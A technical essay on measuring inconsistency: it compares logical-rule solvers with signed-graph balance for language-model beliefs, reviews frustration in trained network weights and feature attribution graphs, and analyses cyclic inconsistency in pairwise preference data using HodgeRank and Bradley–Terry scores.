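Another approach is to train a model to be consistent. According to *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025), LoCo-LMs (2025) adds a term to the training objective that raises the probability that the model's beliefs follow a given set of logical rules.

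### Satisfiability and frustration

The lowest possible value of the solver's objective equals the frustration index when every rule requires two statements to have either the same truth value or opposite ones, every rule has a weight of 1, and changing an answer adds no penalty. In such a graph, the minimal sets of rules that cannot all hold are the unbalanced cycles.

Most rules in belief graphs differ from signed links. Entailment runs in one direction, and two statements that exclude each other can both be false. The table compares these rules with signed links.

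| A | B | A entails B | Positive link | Not both | Negative link |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| accept | accept | obeyed | obeyed | broken | broken |
| accept | reject | broken | broken | obeyed | obeyed |
| reject | accept | obeyed | **broken** | obeyed | obeyed |
| reject | reject | obeyed | obeyed | obeyed | **broken** |

Suppose Rex is a beagle. A model should reject "Rex is a poodle" and accept "Rex is a dog". These answers obey the rule that poodles are dogs, but they would violate a positive link between the two statements, which requires the same answer to both. The model should also reject both "Rex is a cat" and "Rex is a bird", but a negative link would require it to accept one of them. BeliefBank's main rules are all implications or exclusions, so replacing them with signed links would cause false alarms in both kinds of cases.

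Using probabilities doesn't solve the problem. *Is This Your Final Answer?* (2026) defines the probability that A entails B as 1 minus the probability that A is true and B is false. For a randomly chosen dog, "it is a poodle" entails "it is a dog" with probability 1. But if 5% of dogs are poodles, the two statements have the same truth value only 5% of the time. A signed link based on how often their truth values match would be strongly negative, as if being a poodle were the opposite of being a dog.

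Signed links also join only two statements at a time. In REFLEX, "mammals give live birth" and "a giraffe is a mammal" together entail "giraffes give live birth". No combination of signed links among these three statements expresses that rule.

Some recent systems explicitly keep the "not both" reading. In *State Representation and Termination for Recursive Reasoning Systems* (2026), a "contradicts" link makes a graph inconsistent only if the system's confidence in both claims is above a threshold. A statement and its exact negation, however, have a true negative link. *Logic-Regularized Verifier Elicits Reasoning from LLMs* (2026) trains a verifier to give such a pair values that add up to 1.

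REFLEX links each statement to its negation in the same way, and these links contributed more to its consistency than any other type of rule. Removing them from the solver's input lowered consistency on one development set from 96.1% to 90.4%, while removing the implications lowered it to 93.8%. A graph with only these negation links has no cycles, so it is always balanced. The links help because the model sometimes accepts both a statement and its negation, which is a fault in the answers rather than the links.

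### Violated links under the given answers

In the earlier example of a machine with a valve, a light and a pump, the model rejected only the statement about the pump and so violated two links of a balanced graph. A test should therefore count V, the number of links that the model's answers violate, as well as the frustration index, L. *Computing frustration and near-monotonicity in deep neural networks* (2025) makes the same distinction for signed networks in general. It defines an energy for any assignment of +1 or −1 to the nodes, and defines frustration as the lowest energy that any assignment achieves. If all links have equal weight, the energy is V/m, the share of the m links that the assignment violates.

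Even the best possible answers would leave L violations, and better answers could remove the other V − L. If L is 0 and V is 20, the relations are coherent, but the model's answers violate 20 of them. If both are 20, the relations contradict each other, and no other set of answers would violate fewer links.

Adding a node called "true" to the graph lets measures of balance take the model's answers into account. The node has a positive link to each statement the model accepts and a negative link to each one it rejects. A triangle made of "true" and two linked statements is balanced exactly when the answers satisfy the link between those statements. In the machine example, two of the three such triangles are unbalanced. Changing the model's answer about the pump flips that statement's link to "true" and balances the whole graph. If links to "true" are weighted by confidence and the others by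 the weight of the rule, the weighted frustration index of the enlarged graph equals the solver's lowest cost, provided that all the rules are of the "same" or "opposite" type.

Neither V nor this larger graph can show that every answer is the opposite of the correct one, because reversing all the answers is equivalent to switching the "true" node, which leaves the sign of every cycle unchanged.

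### Belief networks in people

Psychologists have used a measure much like V to predict when people will change their minds. Dalege and van der Does (2022), in *Using a cognitive network model of moral and social beliefs*, surveyed 979 Americans about either genetically modified food or childhood vaccines. They asked about moral beliefs, such as whether the technology benefits children, and about what participants thought scientists, doctors and family members believed. They then estimated one network for each topic, using the correlation between each pair of beliefs after controlling for the others. A person's dissonance was

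H = Σ ω(i, j) · |b(i) − b(j)|,

where b(i) is the person's answer on belief i and ω(i, j) is the strength and sign of the tie between beliefs i and j. Differing on two positively linked beliefs raises H, and differing on two negatively linked ones lowers it.

This model gives everyone surveyed about vaccines the same ties, so the network's frustration index would be the same for all of them and could not predict whose beliefs would change. H differs between people because their answers differ. It correlated at 0.24 with how much people's average beliefs changed during a session in which most of them read a message about safety, and at 0.13 with the change over roughly the next ten days. The ties added information, since the correlation within the session fell from 0.22 to 0.16 in a matched comparison when Dalege and van der Does gave every tie the same weight.

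These effects are modest, since a correlation of 0.24 accounts for about 6% of the variation. H also predicted the amount of change better than its direction. Among people who were initially sceptical, those with high dissonance tended to become more sceptical. H was only weakly correlated with how uncomfortable people said they felt (correlations of 0.06 to 0.20), although Dalege and van der Does think their questions measured general feelings about the topic rather than discomfort with inconsistency.

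The ties are also statistical, not logical. Someone who trusts scientists but doubts a vaccine is unusual in this network, but the two beliefs do not contradict each other. A belief graph for a language model would have the same limitation if its ties came from correlations between answers.

### When beliefs spread along signed links

*The fragility of opinion formation in a complex world* (Medo, Mariani and Lü, 2020) models an observer who has to infer most opinions from the links between subjects. The N subjects are divided into two equal camps. Links are positive within a camp and negative between camps, except that each link has the wrong sign with probability β. The observer starts with one correct opinion. It repeatedly picks a subject it has no opinion on, then picks at random one linked subject it has an opinion on. It copies that opinion if the link is positive and reverses it if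 the link is negative. The consistency score of the final opinions is 1 if they all match the camps and about 0 if they are no better than guesses.

Even a few wrong links can greatly reduce consistency. In simulations with 100 subjects and 2% of links wrong, average consistency was 0.80, and a tenth of the runs scored below 0.54 when subjects had four links each on average. With 8% wrong, about 80% of triangles were still balanced, but average consistency was only 0.42 with ten links each. At that consistency, about 71% of the inferred opinions are correct, compared with 50% for guessing.

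The problem gets worse in larger graphs. For well-connected graphs and one initial opinion, Medo and colleagues derive an average consistency of approximately

N^(−2β) / Γ(2 − 2β),

where Γ is the gamma function and the denominator stays between about 0.89 and 1. With β = 0.08, the formula gives about 0.5 for 100 subjects, 0.35 for 1,000 and 0.24 for 10,000. This is because every opinion comes from a chain of links that starts at the initial opinion, and each link in the chain multiplies the expected agreement with the camps by 1 − 2β. Larger graphs have longer chains.

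Consistency stops declining if the observer independently checks a fixed fraction f of the subjects and so starts with correct opinions on them. In large graphs it levels off at f^(2β), which for β = 0.08 is 0.48 when f is 1% and 0.69 when f is 10%. Following the majority of all linked subjects also helps when there are many links, but on the Slashdot and Epinions networks, opinions still became less stable as the number of subjects grew.

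The signs usually contain much more information than this observer uses. If 8% of links are wrong and a subject has ten links to others already in the correct camps, the chance that at least half of its links point to the wrong camp is only about 0.06%. A search for the best colouring of the whole graph should therefore recover the camps almost completely in a case like this. This is a strong reason to consider all the links together, as a solver does, instead of reasoning along one chain at a time.

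Vaccario and colleagues extend the result to human belief networks, but nobody appears to have tested it on a language model. In a related example from BeliefBank, Macaw stopped accepting that a poodle is a dog when the system reminded it of its earlier wrong answer that a poodle is not a mammal. But on average, reminders of relevant earlier answers raised F1 from 69.3 to 79.5, even without the solver. A language model has some knowledge of each statement besides what it can infer from the others, so its errors should spread less than those of Medo and colleagues' observer.

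### Choosing between a solver and a balance measure

Scali and Kyriienko stress that one can test for balance in linear time, whereas computing the frustration index is hard. But linear-time algorithms can also check whether a set of implications and exclusions between pairs of statements can all hold, so speed is a weaker reason to use balance than it may seem. Satisfiability becomes NP-hard in general when rules join three or more statements, as many of REFLEX's do. Finding the smallest repair is NP-hard for both signed links and logical rules.

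Questioning the model may take more resources than the computation. With 100 statements, there are 4,950 pairs to label but only 100 answers to collect, so anyone who has labelled the links should also collect the answers and count the broken rules, using the correct meaning of each rule. The count takes one pass over the rules and no search.

A balance test is a useful first screen for statements that are equivalent to one another or exact negations, such as many wordings of the same few claims. An unbalanced cycle of equivalence and negation links is a contradiction, and adding one-way rules cannot remove it. But statements that pass the test can still contradict each other through one-way rules. Suppose A entails both B and "not B", and "not A" also entails both. These rules cannot all hold, but the graph is balanced because its only signed links join each statement to its negation.

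A solver is better when many rules hold in only one direction or join several statements, or when the aim is to correct a model's answers. The frustration index is better for comparing the relations in different graphs, because it needs no confidence scores and researchers have developed null models for it. A solver's results depend on how its user weights confidence in the answers against the rules. REFLEX has nine such settings, which Kassner and colleagues tuned on separate data. In BeliefBank, the balance of weights was enough to make the solver classify a rat as a cat.

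## Signed weights inside trained neural networks

Concept graphs and belief graphs are built from a model's answers to questions, but a neural network's weights already form a signed graph, because each weight is a positive or negative number. *Computing frustration and near-monotonicity in deep neural networks*, a 2025 paper by Joel Wendin, Erik Larsson and Claudio Altafini, measures how far such graphs are from balance. It appears to be the most direct use of the frustration index on trained models so far.

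### From weights to a signed graph

A neural network consists of units arranged in layers. Each unit multiplies the outputs of earlier units by its weights, adds up the results and a constant called the bias, and passes the total through an activation function. A common one is ReLU, which outputs the total if it is positive and 0 otherwise. In the network's signed graph, each unit is a node, and each weight is a link with the same sign and strength. Signals only run forwards, but balance doesn't depend on the direction of links, so two routes from one unit to another form a cycle.

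Consider a network with one input x, two hidden ReLU units and one output y. The first hidden unit has a weight of +1 from x and +1 to y, and the second has −1 from x and −1 to y. Raising x makes the first unit push y up more and the second push y down less. The signs along each route multiply to +1, so the four links form a balanced cycle and y never falls when x rises. In this case, y = x. If the second unit's weight to y is +1 instead of −1, its route becomes negative and the cycle becomes unbalanced. The network then computes y = |x|, which falls until x reaches 0 and rises afterwards.

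A function is monotone if moving its inputs in a certain direction can only move each output one way. Wendin and colleagues prove that a network with a balanced graph is monotone, and the two camps determine the directions. Raising the inputs in the red camp and lowering those in the blue camp never lowers a red output or raises a blue one.

The converse is false. If both hidden units have a weight of +1 from x, and their weights to y are +2 and −1, the cycle is unbalanced, but y still never falls as x rises because the positive route always outweighs the negative one. Biologists study the same structures in cells, and *Dynamic response phenotypes and model discrimination in systems and synthetic biology* (2025) calls two routes between the same nodes coherent if their signs match and incoherent if they differ.

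The proof requires activation functions that never decrease, such as ReLU. A ReLU unit either passes on a small change in its total or blocks it, so the input can remove links from the graph but cannot reverse their signs. GELU and SiLU, which many language models use, fall slightly before they rise, so a positive weight can sometimes have a negative effect. Language models also multiply signals together, and their attention patterns change with the prompt. Their weights therefore don't define a single signed graph with fixed effects.

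### Frustration in seven image classifiers

Wendin and colleagues tested ShuffleNet, SqueezeNet, ResNet18, and two versions each of AlexNet and GoogLeNet, all trained to classify photographs from the ImageNet dataset. These convolutional networks apply the same small filters of weights at many positions in an image, so each filter weight appears in the graph as many links. The networks have 1.2 million to 61 million adjustable parameters, but their graphs have 280 million to 2.8 billion links. The graphs leave out the biases, and layers that pool neighbouring units get small positive links.

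Frustration here is the share of the total absolute weight that lies on violated links under the best colouring. These graphs are too large for exact solvers, so the study uses a simple search. The search repeatedly changes the colour of the unit whose violated links outweigh its satisfied ones by the most, and stops when no single change lowers the frustration. The study runs this search from 80 starting points for each trained network and keeps the lowest value.

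They then compared the trained weights with three randomised versions.

| Weights | What the version keeps | Frustration |
|---|---|---|
| Trained | Everything | About 0.4 |
| Shuffled within each layer | Each layer's set of weights and its convolutional structure | Higher than trained |
| Shuffled across layers | The overall set of weights and the places of the links | Higher still |
| Redrawn at random, as before training | The architecture and its convolutional structure | About 0.5 |

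The first three rows came in this order for all seven networks. The differences are small, though, and 0.5 is also the maximum. A frustration of 0.4 corresponds to a normalised frustration F of only 0.2, compared with 0.92 for the yeast gene network. Wendin and colleagues call 0.4 rather far from balance.

The significance test gives p-values below 10^−50, but its sample is the 80 searches of one trained network. The test therefore shows that the search gives repeatable results, but it is only weak evidence about whether other trained networks would behave the same way. The agreement among all seven networks is better evidence of this.

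Part of the drop from 0.5 may occur simply because weights of one sign outweigh those of the other. Suppose 60% of the weight between each layer and the next is negative. If no links skip layers, colouring the layers alternately red and blue violates only 40% of the weight, even if the weights are otherwise random. Shuffling within layers preserves this excess of one sign, so the excess cannot explain why the trained weights did better than the shuffled ones.

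But none of the three randomisations preserves each unit's ratio of positive to negative weights, which made a large difference in the social networks. If some filters have mostly negative weights and others mostly positive ones, recolouring the units with mostly negative incoming weights can lower the frustration without any coordination between layers. Shuffling the weights only within each filter would test this, and it is the follow-up experiment I would choose first.

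For each of about 500 images, they also measured the frustration of the active part of the network, leaving out units that ReLU had set to 0. This frustration was nearly always lower than that of the whole network. Some of the drop would probably occur with random weights too, because a unit is active only if its total input is positive, so the remaining links tend to be positive.

### Near-monotone behaviour

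A frustrated network can still behave somewhat like a monotone one. To test this, Wendin and colleagues took 1,000 images, raised the red inputs and lowered the blue ones by random amounts, and recorded how many of the 1,000 class scores moved as their colours predicted. None would move the wrong way in a monotone network, and about half would in a network with no monotone tendency. A large majority in either direction counted as near-monotone, because frustration does not determine whether the positive or the negative routes dominate.

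Their measure, λ, is the largest value for which the share of class scores moving as predicted differs from 50% by at least λ in at least 2λ of the trials. For example, λ = 0.2 means that in at least 40% of trials, at least 70% of the class scores moved as predicted or at least 70% moved the opposite way. The trained networks had λ values between 0.1 and 0.25. Networks with redrawn weights, and trained networks tested with random directions, almost never exceeded 0.05. For any one image, changing the size of the change usually didn't affect whether most scores moved as predicted or the opposite way.

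Random directions may be too weak a baseline. The filters repeat across the image, so the computed colouring probably does too, and the change to the image resembles a regular pattern. A random direction resembles noise, which convolutional networks partly average out. Random directions with the same regularity would be a fairer baseline.

The predicted class stayed the same in about 90% of cases for changes of size 4, which Wendin and colleagues take as a sign of robustness. But a change of that size alters each number in an input image by only about 0.01 when spread over all of the roughly 150,000 numbers.

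The study suggests that near-monotonicity is a form of implicit regularisation, a simplicity that training produces without being designed to. If so, it might help explain why trained networks work on new images. The study does not test this link, but one could do so by measuring frustration in networks trained on randomly assigned labels. Such networks can memorise their training images but have nothing general to learn.

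### Opposing routes are not contradictions

In an unbalanced cycle of weights, one unit affects another in opposite ways along two routes, and the two effects add together. They don't contradict each other, just as exercise can both burn energy and increase appetite.

Opposing routes also make useful computations possible. If x is the difference between two yes-or-no inputs, coded as 1 and 0, the unbalanced network that computes |x| outputs 1 when the inputs differ and 0 when they match. No monotone network can do this, because raising the first input from 0 to 1 must raise the output when the second input is 0 and lower it when the second is 1.

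Zimmermann and Loho (2026), in *Hidden Monotonicity*, show that any ReLU network equals one monotone network minus another. The construction rests on the identity

ReLU(a − b) = max(a, b) − b,

where both terms on the right can only rise as a and b rise. They also trained networks of this form to recognise handwritten digits, and fed the second part an inverted image. The first part responded mainly to strokes that were present and the second to strokes that were missing. Missing strokes are what distinguish a 3 from an 8, so a classifier needs evidence against an answer as well as for it. Training a network to have as little frustration as possible could make it worse at its task.

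A single unit often responds to several unrelated things rather than to one concept, so the sign of a weight between two units does not show whether two concepts agree. The lower frustration of trained image classifiers is therefore evidence of some order in their weights, but not of consistency among their concepts.

### Signed graphs of learned features

To get closer to concepts, interpretability researchers break the activity of units down into features, patterns that often have a recognisable meaning. They find these by training a second network, such as a sparse autoencoder or a transcoder, to reproduce the original network's activity using only a few features at a time. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that a graph of features may be more meaningful than a graph of units, but that it also depends on the method used to find the features. Several studies have built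 signed graphs of features since 2025, but none appears to have computed the graphs' frustration index or share of balanced cycles.

In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) draw an attribution graph for a language model's response to a single prompt. The weight of the link from one feature to another is the first feature's activity multiplied by its direct effect on the second, with the attention patterns held fixed. The weight is positive if the first feature promotes the second and negative if it inhibits it. After pruning, a graph often has hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of links, which may be small enough to compute its frustration index exactly.

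By default, however, these graphs show only active features. In one circuit, features for known people and places suppress a group of "can't answer" features. When the suppression succeeds, the suppressed features and the negative links to them disappear from the graph. A balance test on the default graph would therefore miss some of the most important inhibition. Relatedly, *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin* (2026) found that attribution graphs predicted the effects of an intervention far better when the method recalculated which features would be active afterwards.

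Opposing routes seem to be common in language models. In *ADAG*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) traced circuits of neurons in Llama 3.1 8B and often found neurons with similar inputs but opposite effects on the output. Two such neurons form an unbalanced cycle if they share an input that affects both in the same way. When a standard method sorted the neurons into 16 clusters, 14.4% of pairs within a cluster had opposite effects on every output score studied. The paper's own clustering method, designed to keep such neurons apart, reduced the share to 0.1%. Arora and colleagues treat the opposition as a reason to describe the neurons separately, not as a fault in the model.

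A post on the forum LessWrong, *applying network motif analysis to transformer attribution*, comes closest to counting cycles. It reports that feedforward loops, in which A affects C both directly and through B, were more common in all 99 attribution graphs it examined than expected under a null model that kept each node's number of incoming and outgoing links and the order of the layers. LessWrong rejected the post under its rule against work that relies on language models, so these numbers need independent confirmation.

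Each feedforward loop is a triangle, so a balance test would only need the signs of its links. The post gives these signs for a few examples. In a graph for a question about the capital of the state containing Dallas, five of the six loops the post describes had only positive links. The sixth was unbalanced because it had one negative link. That link partly dampened the generic answer "a capital" and may have helped the specific answer, "Austin", so the imbalance may have been useful.

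Researchers also need to check what a sign means before they count cycles. Kendiukhov (2026), in *Causal Circuit Tracing Reveals Distinct Computational Architectures in Single-Cell Foundation Models*, switched off features in two models of gene activity and measured how later features changed. Across four experiments, the paper classifies 65% to 89% of the links as inhibitory, but it defines a link as inhibitory when switching off one feature lowers another. The first feature therefore normally supports the second, so most of these links would be positive in a signed graph of excitation and inhibition.

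Other studies define links by correlation. Harshavardhan (2026), in *Feature Rivalry in Sparse Autoencoder Representations*, looked for pairs of features in Gemma-2-2B whose activity was negatively correlated across questions. At two of the 13 layers tested, the negative correlations were significantly stronger for questions on which the model's answers varied a lot. For 15 of 20 such pairs, pushing the model's activity towards one feature and away from the other changed more answers than pushing it in a random direction, though the average gap was small (20% of answers against 14%). The study does not examine cycles.

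Extending it to triangles would require care, because correlations constrain one another. For three correlations a, b and c among the same three features,

1 + 2abc − a² − b² − c² ≥ 0.

If all three correlations are stronger than 0.5 in absolute value, this inequality can hold only if their product is positive. A researcher who keeps only correlations stronger than 0.5 will therefore find that every triangle is balanced, whatever the model has learned. Links measured by switching features off do not have this bias, so they are a better basis for a balance test.

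## Why a preference cycle is not an unbalanced cycle

Balance ignores the direction of a link. This is fine for word relations and network weights, since synonyms are synonyms in either order and a weight has the same sign in both directions. But direction matters for a preference, because "A beats B" read backwards is "B loses to A". If we convert preferences to plus and minus signs and count the unbalanced cycles, the count doesn't measure whether the preferences are consistent.

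### Eight outcomes for three responses

Suppose a judge compares each pair of three responses, numbered 1, 2 and 3, once and without ties. The comparisons form a signed graph if each pair gets a plus when the lower-numbered response wins and a minus when the higher-numbered one wins.

| 1 and 2 | 1 and 3 | 2 and 3 | Product | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| + | + | + | + | Ranking 1, 2, 3 |
| + | − | − | + | Ranking 3, 1, 2 |
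| − | − | + | + | Ranking 2, 3, 1 |
| − | + | − | + | Cycle: 1 beats 3, 3 beats 2, 2 beats 1 |
| + | + | − | − | Ranking 1, 3, 2 |
| − | + | + | − | Ranking 2, 1, 3 |
| − | − | − | − | Ranking 3, 2, 1 |
| + | − | + | − | Cycle: 1 beats 2, 2 beats 3, 3 beats 1 |

Of the eight outcomes, four have a positive product of signs and four have a negative one, and each group contains three rankings and one cycle. If the judge decides each comparison by a fair coin toss, the chance of a cycle is therefore one in four whether or not the triangle is balanced.

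The product depends on how the responses are numbered. Swapping the numbers of responses 1 and 2 flips the sign between them and swaps the positions of the other two signs, so the product flips even though nobody's preferences have changed.

No rule for assigning signs can show which option won unless it depends on the options' names. Swapping the names A and B turns "A beats B" into "B beats A", so a rule that doesn't depend on names must give both results the same sign. Every comparison would then have the same sign, whichever option won.

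Research on social networks already has a test that takes direction into account, based on status theory. *Patterns of link reciprocity in directed, signed networks* gives an example in which one person looks up to a second, the second looks up to a third, and the third looks down on the first. The triangle is unbalanced, but it fits a status order with the first person at the bottom. *Negative Link Prediction in Social Media* tests for such an order by reversing every negative link, making it positive, and checking whether the three arrows form a loop, which amounts to looking for a preference cycle. On Epinions, 95% of triangles have no loop and so pass the test, but this is less impressive than it looks because 75% would pass if each arrow pointed at random.

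### Numbers that change sign when read backwards

A label can record a link's direction only if it changes when one reads the link backwards. In a gain graph, the labels come from a group, which is a set of elements that one can combine and undo. Reading a link backwards replaces its label with the label's inverse, the element that undoes it. Signed graphs are gain graphs whose only labels are +1 and −1. Each of these is its own inverse, since −1 times −1 is 1, so a sign is the same in both directions.

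For comparisons, the labels can be log odds. Write ℓ(A, B) for the log odds of preferring A to B. Then ℓ(B, A) = −ℓ(A, B), and one combines log odds by adding them. The comparisons are consistent if the log odds add up to zero around every cycle. For three responses, this means

ℓ(A, B) + ℓ(B, C) + ℓ(C, A) = 0.

*Statistical ranking and combinatorial Hodge theory* (Jiang, Lim and colleagues, 2008) points out that currencies follow the same rule. On 6 November 2007, a dollar bought 0.6869 euros, a euro bought 0.6974 pounds and a pound bought 2.0875 dollars. These rates multiply to 1.0000, so nobody could profit by trading around the loop, and their logarithms sum to 0. The exchange rates could therefore all be calculated from a single value for each currency.

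Rybnikov and Zaslavsky note in *Cycle and Circle Tests of Balance in Gain Graphs* that the κ checks described for signed graphs, one for each link beyond those needed to join the nodes, are enough here too, so one does not have to check every cycle. The number of checks that fail depends on which links one chooses to join the nodes. For signed graphs, the lowest possible number of failures is the frustration index, according to *Signed Network Structural Analysis and Applications with a Focus on Balance Theory* (2019).

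Checking the triangles is also enough if people have compared every pair, but it may not be if some pairs are missing. Jiang and colleagues draw a graph of six items in which every triangle adds up to zero but the outer loop of six does not.

### When Bradley–Terry scores exist

*Attention Limited Reward Learning* (Xing, 2026) proves that Bradley–Terry scores can reproduce all the log odds if and only if the log odds add up to zero around every cycle. The proof assumes that chains of comparisons connect all the items.

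If the scores exist, going around a cycle adds each score once and subtracts it once, so the total is zero.

For the other direction, suppose every cycle adds up to zero. Choose any item R and give it a score of 0. To score another item, follow a chain of comparisons from it to R and add up the log odds along the way. The choice of chain makes no difference. If two chains gave different totals, going out along one and back along the other would make a loop with a nonzero total, and at least one cycle within that loop would have a nonzero total too. Now take any compared pair, A and B. One chain from A to R goes first to B and then along B's chain, so

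s(A) = ℓ(A, B) + s(B).

Subtracting s(B) from both sides gives the Bradley–Terry formula, ℓ(A, B) = s(A) − s(B). The scores are unique, except that one can add the same constant to all of them.

This is the colouring argument for signed graphs, with numbers in place of the two colours. *Coordinatewise Balanced Covering for Linear Gain Graphs* (2026) gives the same proof for links labelled with strings of bits. Signs are the case where each string has one bit.

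The proof also assumes that no result is certain, because the log odds are infinite if A wins every vote. Xing avoids this in practice by adding half a vote to each side.

Consistent comparisons can still be wrong. If people favour familiar formats or concise answers, they in effect add a fixed bonus to each response's score. The bonuses cancel around every cycle, so the test cannot detect them. Adding them is the numerical version of switching, which *Lattice point counts for the Shi arrangement and other affinographic hyperplane arrangements* also defines for graphs with numbers on their links. For the same reason, the balance test cannot detect that a language model has reversed a concept.

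The way developers collect data can also guarantee consistency. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, consider data in which the preferred and the rejected response to a prompt come independently from two separate distributions. They prove that such data always fit the Bradley–Terry model, with the score

s(y) = log(p₊(y) / p₋(y)),

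where p₊(y) and p₋(y) are the probabilities of drawing y as the preferred and as the rejected response. A developer might build a dataset by pairing each answer from a strong model with one from a weak model and always labelling the strong model's answer as better. Apart from sampling noise, these data would pass the cycle test even if many of the labels were wrong.

### The score part and the cyclic part

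Log odds estimated from real votes almost never add up to exactly zero, so one needs to measure how far they are from consistency. Jiang and colleagues' method, HodgeRank, looks for the scores that minimise

Σ w(i, j) · (ℓ(i, j) − (s(i) − s(j)))²,

where the sum runs over the compared pairs and w(i, j) is the number of votes on a pair. The method splits each ℓ(i, j) into a score part, s(i) − s(j), and a remainder c(i, j), the cyclic part. With the best scores, the weighted cyclic part adds up to zero at every item: whatever an item gains against some opponents, it loses against others. The cyclic part is like water circulating through pipes with no tap and no drain.

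The two parts are at right angles in the geometric sense, so their squared sizes add up:

Σ w · ℓ² = Σ w · (s(i) − s(j))² + Σ w · c².

The cyclic share is the last term divided by the first. It is 0 if the scores reproduce every log odds exactly and 1 if they reproduce nothing, as when A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each 70% of the time. In one set of human votes on language models, Xing found a cyclic share of 4.2%.

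The calculation is a least-squares problem with one unknown per item, and its running time grows at most with the cube of the number of items. If every pair has the same number of votes, an item's score is its average log odds against all the items, with 0 for the item against itself.

The cyclic part also has two components. The local part consists of flows around triangles, while the harmonic part adds up to zero around every triangle but not around some longer loops. If people have compared every pair, there is no harmonic part. Jiang and colleagues suggest that when the inconsistency is mostly local, the ranking is unreliable for items ranked close together but can be trusted for items ranked far apart.

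They tried the method on Netflix ratings of six films, comparing only ratings that the same customer gave in the same month. They report a cyclic share of 0.30 when counting only which film each customer rated higher, and 0.77 when using the differences between ratings. These numbers need caution, because the same table gives 1.15 for a third method, and a share cannot exceed 1.

The search for the source of the inconsistency is more convincing. For each triangle, Jiang and colleagues divided a third of the total around it by the score difference between two of its films. The result exceeded 1 only twice, at 3.6 and 4.1, both times for *Witness* and *October Sky*. The circulating preference was therefore several times larger than the difference in their scores, and different ranking methods did put these two films in different orders.

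### Scores that reverse the majority

Xing gives an example in which the best-fitting scores contradict the voters. The log odds are ε for A over B, ε for A over C and 5ε for B over C, where ε is a small positive number. Every majority agrees with the order A, B, C. But the total around the loop from A to B to C and back to A is ε + 5ε − ε = 5ε, so no scores can reproduce all three log odds.

With equally many votes on each pair, HodgeRank splits the log odds as follows.

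| Comparison | Log odds | Score part | Cyclic part |
|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | ε | −2ε/3 | 5ε/3 |
| B over C | 5ε | 10ε/3 | 5ε/3 |
| C over A | −ε | −8ε/3 | 5ε/3 |

If C's score is 0, A's is 8ε/3 and B's is 10ε/3, so B comes first. The squared log odds add up to 27ε² and the squares of the cyclic part add up to 25ε²/3, so the cyclic share is 31%. For small ε, the Bradley–Terry model gives the same scores, and Xing reports that B still comes first at ε = 0.4.

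At that value, A beats B and C with about 60% of the vote each, and B beats C with about 88%. With 100 votes on each pair, A wins 120 votes in total and B wins 128. When every pair has the same number of votes, the Bradley–Terry model ranks items by their total votes, so B's large win over C puts it ahead of A. The fitted model gives A only a 47% chance of beating B. A developer who used these scores to train another model would train it to favour B over A, although most people prefer A.

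Xing attributes the example to limited attention. Suppose the true values of A, B and C are 2, 1 and 0, and the log odds equal the difference in value multiplied by how easily people notice it. C's faults might be obvious next to B, while A's advantages are hard to see. If people noticed differences equally well in every pair, the log odds would be consistent and the scores would rank the options correctly.

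The votes alone cannot confirm this explanation. Xing proves that any values are compatible with the votes if people can also have a default leaning for each pair. The same votes could also come from 100 perfectly attentive people with different tastes: 48 who rank the responses ABC, 12 BAC, 28 BCA, and 12 CAB. A high cyclic share therefore does not show that any individual is inconsistent.

Collecting more votes in the same proportions would not change the result, but changing the proportions could. Pukdee and colleagues show that fitting the Bradley–Terry model minimises the mismatch between predicted and actual preferences, weighted by how often each pair appears. If the pair B and C received less than a third as many votes as each of the other pairs, the least-squares solution would put A first again. So when the comparisons are inconsistent, the top-scoring response can depend on which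 pairs the developer chose to show people.

### Cyclic triples and the fewest reversals

The example has a large cyclic share but no preference cycle. Jiang and colleagues distinguish intransitivity, which depends only on which option wins each comparison, from inconsistency, which also depends on the margin. The log odds around a preference cycle are all positive, so they cannot sum to zero. Consistent comparisons therefore contain no preference cycles, but inconsistent comparisons may also contain none. A dataset with a small cyclic share can still contain preference cycles. If three similar responses beat one another in a circle with 51% of the vote, they add very little to the cyclic share of a dataset with many lopsided comparisons.

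The cyclic share is also misleading if one codes each win as +1 and each loss as −1, which is tempting when there is only one vote per pair. The total around a triangle is then 1 or −1 for a ranking and 3 or −3 for a cycle, but never 0. A perfect ranking of n items gets a cyclic share of

1 − 2(n + 1) / (3n).

This is 11% for three items and 27% for ten, and it approaches a third as n grows. A judge whose preferences all fit a single ranking would therefore look quite inconsistent.

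Measures that use only wins and losses avoid this problem. One is the number of cyclic triples, meaning sets of three items that form a preference cycle. If a judge has compared every pair, the win totals are enough to count them. A triple without a cycle has exactly one item that beats the other two, so if item i has k(i) wins,

cyclic triples = n(n − 1)(n − 2)/6 − Σ k(i) · (k(i) − 1)/2.

Another measure is the smallest number of comparisons that one would have to reverse to leave no preference cycles. This number is the size of the smallest feedback arc set, a set of links that includes at least one from every directed cycle. *Tournament Ranking* (Song, Yang and Zang, 2026) describes the problem in terms of sport, as finding the ranking with the fewest upsets, in which a lower-ranked player beats a higher-ranked one.

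These two measures differ in the same way as the triangle index and the frustration index. Suppose a judge ranks eight responses from 1 to 8 but prefers response 8 to response 1. That preference creates six cyclic triples, one for each response in between, but reversing it removes them all.

Counting cyclic triples can miss longer cycles if some pairs have not been compared. Suppose A beats B, B beats C, C beats D and D beats A, while a fifth response, E, beats all four. Nobody has compared A with C or B with D. Every triangle then contains E and has a clear order, yet the other four responses form a cycle. This cannot happen if the log odds around every triangle add up to zero, because adding the four triangles together cancels the links to E, so the log odds around the other four responses must also add up to zero.

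Finding the fewest reversals is about as hard as computing the frustration index. For both problems, one pass over the links is enough to check for a fault, but finding the smallest repair is NP-hard, even when every pair is linked. In that case, polynomial-time methods can get within any chosen percentage of the best answer. Song and colleagues cite such a method for reversals, and *Linear Time Approximation Schemes for the Gale-Berlekamp Game and Related Minimization Problems* (Karpinski and Schudy, 2008) gives one for dividing a signed graph into two groups.

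Sparser graphs are harder to approximate. For reversals, the best guaranteed factor that Song and colleagues cite grows slowly with the number of items n, in proportion to log n · log log n. For the frustration index, guaranteeing any constant factor is NP-hard. That result depended on the Unique Games Conjecture until AI proved the conjecture. *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026) describes the proof, which OpenAI released in October 2026.

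None of this matters much for a prompt with only a few responses. Five responses have 120 possible rankings, so a program can try them all. Song and colleagues also mention that, for five items, the fewest reversals needed to remove every preference cycle equals the largest number of cycles that share no comparison. Listing that many such cycles therefore proves that no repair with fewer reversals exists.

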